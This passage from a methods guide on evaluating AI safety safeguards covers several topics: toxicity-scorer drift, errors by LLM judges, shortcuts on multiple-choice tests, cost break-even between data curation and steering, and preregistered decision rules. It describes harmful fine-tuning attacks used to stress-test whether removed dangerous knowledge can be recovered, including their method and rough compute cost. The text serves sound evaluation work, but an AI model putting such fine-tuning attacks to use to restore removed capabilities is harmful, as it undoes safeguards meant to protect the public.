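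#### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective API without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, whose original scores dated from 2020. The number that counted as toxic fell from about 21,700 to 11,700. When they rescored the outputs of 37 models in a public benchmark less than a year old, 24 models changed rank on its main toxicity measure.

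The drift can make the wrong method look better. Rescoring one detoxification method's outputs only months after its publication lowered the average of the highest toxicity scores from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied an older method's result from its paper could have mistaken a change in the scorer for progress. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every output and scoring all the cells together with a fixed version of the scorer.

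Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will allow some comparisons with older work. For new experiments, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores.

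#### Judges that disagree with people

Many studies now use a language model to judge whether answers are safe. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering in models that process audio, people labelled 500 answers without knowing which model or safeguard had produced them. The judge had flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe (1.6%).

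Errors of this kind can change the conclusion about two methods even if they are equally common in every cell. If the judge flags a share *f* of safe answers and a share *s* of unsafe ones,

measured rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × true rate.

The table applies SARSteer's error rates to the invented example.

| | True rate | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 40% | 47.6% |
| Either method alone | 30% | 39.1% |
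| Both methods | 22% | 32.3% |
| Product rule's prediction for both | 22.5% | 32.1% |

The combination reduces harm slightly more than the product rule predicts, but the judge's count makes it look slightly less effective than predicted. This distortion grows as harmful outputs become rarer.

An experimenter can reverse the formula using *f* and *s* from human labels, but the errors may differ between cells. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges became less reliable on outputs from models and defences other than those used to validate them. Welbl and colleagues found that the classifier exaggerated toxicity more when they combined methods, so the cell with both methods may have the least trustworthy score. People should therefore label a sample of outputs from every cell, without knowing which cell each output came from.

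*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at judging explicit content, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

#### Shortcuts and familiar tests

Models can answer some questions on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio by using shortcuts like choosing the longest answer, so a model can keep much of its score even after a filter removes the knowledge being tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varies between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and recommends testing with both.

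The final test prompts should also come from a different source than the examples used to build the safeguard. A steering direction extracted from one dataset may work best on that dataset, and preference training may teach a model to handle only the kind of prompt in its training pairs.

Finally, the experiment should test each model after further fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful. Without this step, RMU would have beaten filtering in Rathi and Radford's comparison. O'Brien and colleagues ran four harmful fine-tuning attacks on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained a small set of added weights. Such attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is much less computing than pretraining requires.

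### When does curation pay for itself?

Curation costs a lot once, while many algorithms cost a little for every query. If both reach the same harm rate and preserve ability equally well, they cost the same after

break-even queries = (filtering + retraining − setting up the algorithm) / extra cost per query.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the one-time costs. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $4 an hour, training costs about $63,000. The filter used a small share of the operations but a much larger share of the processor time, which cost about $11,500 at the same hourly price.

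Suppose that an algorithm costs $5,000 to set up and $0.0002 per query (both figures are invented).

| Situation | One-time cost of curation | Break-even | At a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only for the filter | $75,000 | 350 million queries | nearly a year |
| Training a new model anyway | $11,500 | 32.5 million queries | about a month |

Curation is much more attractive to a developer who is about to train a new model. Preference training and steering add almost nothing to the cost of each query, so they may stay cheaper than curation for as long as the model is in use.

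Deciding whether to use both methods requires a different calculation. In the invented example, adding the algorithm to a model with curated data prevents 8 harmful answers per 100 risky prompts. If one query in 1,000 is risky, the algorithm prevents one harmful answer per 12,500 queries. Each prevented answer costs $2.50, plus a share of the set-up cost. That is cheap if the answer would have given serious help with a weapon, but perhaps expensive if it would have been a mild insult.

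### Write the decision rule first

An experimenter with a grid of 16 cells, several tests and two measures of interaction has many ways to find a favourable result afterwards. They should therefore publish the main test, the permitted loss of ability, the budget and the smallest difference that matters before training starts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did part of this by registering its main evaluation method in advance.

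One option "beats" another only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between them lies beyond a margin of 3 percentage points. It "does not" beat the other if the whole interval falls short of that margin.

| Result at the agreed cost and loss of ability | Decision |
|---|---|
| The filter does not beat random removal of the same amount | Treat the filter as a failure and consider only the algorithm |
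| The combination beats both single methods | Use both |
| The combination does not beat the better single method, and curation beats the algorithm | Use curation alone |
| The combination does not beat the better single method, and the algorithm beats curation | Use the algorithm alone |
| No option beats another | Use the cheaper single method for the expected number of queries |
| An interval includes the margin | Add training runs before deciding |

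Suppose the invented rates come from five independent training runs per cell, with 1,000 outputs each and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The combination's 8-point lead over either method alone then has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 11.5 points. Under the rule, we would use both methods, provided that the filter has also beaten random removal. The 2-point interaction would not be statistically distinguishable from zero, but the decision doesn't depend on it.

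A company that releases its weights should apply the rule to the harm rates after the fine-tuning attacks, measured without any safeguard that an attacker can simply switch off. For dangerous knowledge, it could instead compare how much fine-tuning text each model needs to recover that knowledge. The margin should then be a ratio, such as twice as much text. The company should also set a minimum amount in advance, because twice a very small amount would still be little obstacle to an attacker.
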